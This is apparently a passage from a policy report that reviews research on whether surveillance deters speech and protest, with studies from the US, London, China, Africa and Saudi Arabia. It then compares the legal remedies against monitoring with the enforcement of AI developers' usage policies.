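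### Does surveillance change what people say or attend?

Most of the research deals with speaking and reading online rather than marching. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* is one of two studies from 2016 that are still the usual starting point. It compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the NSA in June 2013. Penney took the subjects from keywords that Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the method. The study measured real behaviour, but its findings about reading online may not apply to attending protests.

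Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) reports an experiment with 255 people. Some read a reminder that the government monitors online activity, and all then saw a Facebook post about US air strikes on the Islamic State. The reminder had the most effect on people who thought such monitoring was justified. They became less willing to speak when they believed others disagreed with them. The experiment measured only what people said they would do about one post, straight after a reminder.

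Newer studies are more relevant to protest. The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, surveyed just over 1,000 Londoners about live facial recognition in 2019. Thirty-eight percent of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used it. That is a large share, but people often overstate how they would react, and the question was about cameras at events in general rather than protests in particular.

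*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined data on local governments' purchases of facial recognition in China with reports of actual unrest. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, and this effect was weaker where police had bought more of the technology. The comparison is clever because police can't influence the weather. But it can't distinguish people who stayed home out of fear from people the police stopped, and protesters in China risk far more than most protesters in the United States.

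*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), by Murray, Fussey and colleagues, draws on interviews with people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including activists and journalists. Interviewees described censoring themselves, trusting each other less and withdrawing from political groups. Such interviews can show how surveillance deters people, but not how common these effects are. They do suggest that organisers may lose trust in one another before a movement loses any marchers, which a study that counts attendance would miss.

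Repression can also backfire. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, analysed more than 300 million tweets from Saudi Arabia. Well-known critics posted less dissent after the government imprisoned them, while their followers posted more. Prison is much harsher than monitoring, so the result doesn't apply directly to monitoring, but it is a reason not to assume every crackdown reduces protest.

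The most direct recent US evidence of an effect on protesters comes from unions suing over the monitoring of noncitizens. EFF reports that the programme has silenced both citizens and noncitizens, and the unions' survey found members who post less and attend fewer protests. Their complaint, filed by EFF (2026), describes people deleting accounts and avoiding demonstrations that others might photograph and post online. The unions gathered this evidence for a lawsuit, from members who chose to answer, and had no comparison group. It is good evidence that some people have changed their behaviour, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

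No published study seems to isolate how the alerts that emergency offices and police buy from vendors affect protesters. Most protesters have probably never heard of First Alert, one of these services, and monitoring can't frighten people who don't know about it, though it can still lead to an arrest. Disclosing the monitoring, for example through public logs, may therefore cause some of the chilling effect. Secrecy is still worse, because people who suspect monitoring can't find out how much police collect.

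### Who can sue, who can inspect and what happens next

Developers' usage policies restrict some monitoring that the law does not, but protesters can't enforce those policies. The table compares the policies with the main legal rules.

| Rule | Who can sue | Who can inspect | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | People who can show a specific harm | Nobody routinely, but a lawsuit can force disclosure | Court orders, sometimes damages |
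| Privacy Act | Citizens and permanent residents affected by a record | Inspectors general and Congress | Deletion in some cases, damages if the breach was wilful |
| 28 CFR Part 23 | The rule gives the person on file no right to sue | Federal grant officials | Fines or loss of funding |
| Memphis decree | The ACLU of Tennessee | The court and, from 2018, its monitor | Training, reports and further orders |
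| EU data protection law | The person whose data it is | Data protection authorities | Orders to stop or delete, compensation, and fines on companies |
| Developer's usage policy | The developer, under its contract | The developer, if it can see the traffic | Warning, suspension or a ban |

A developer can act much faster than a court. OpenAI can close an account the day it finds a breach, while the ACLU of Tennessee waited more than a year and a half for its ruling. Developers can also restrict private companies, which aren't bound by the First Amendment or the Privacy Act.

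Developers cannot force anyone to hand over evidence. Judge McCalla could order Memphis to list its search terms, but Anthropic had no such power over the Pentagon. A developer can also change its policy or grant a customer an exception in private, while Memphis had to ask a judge in open court for changes to its restrictions.

The two kinds of rule can support each other. If a developer or vendor keeps records of what an agency requested, a court can demand them as evidence. Those records could show whether the government keeps files on people because they watch its agents, the question that stalled the Maine case. They would also contain names that protesters don't want police to have, so a developer that kept them for accountability would have to protect them from the same agencies.
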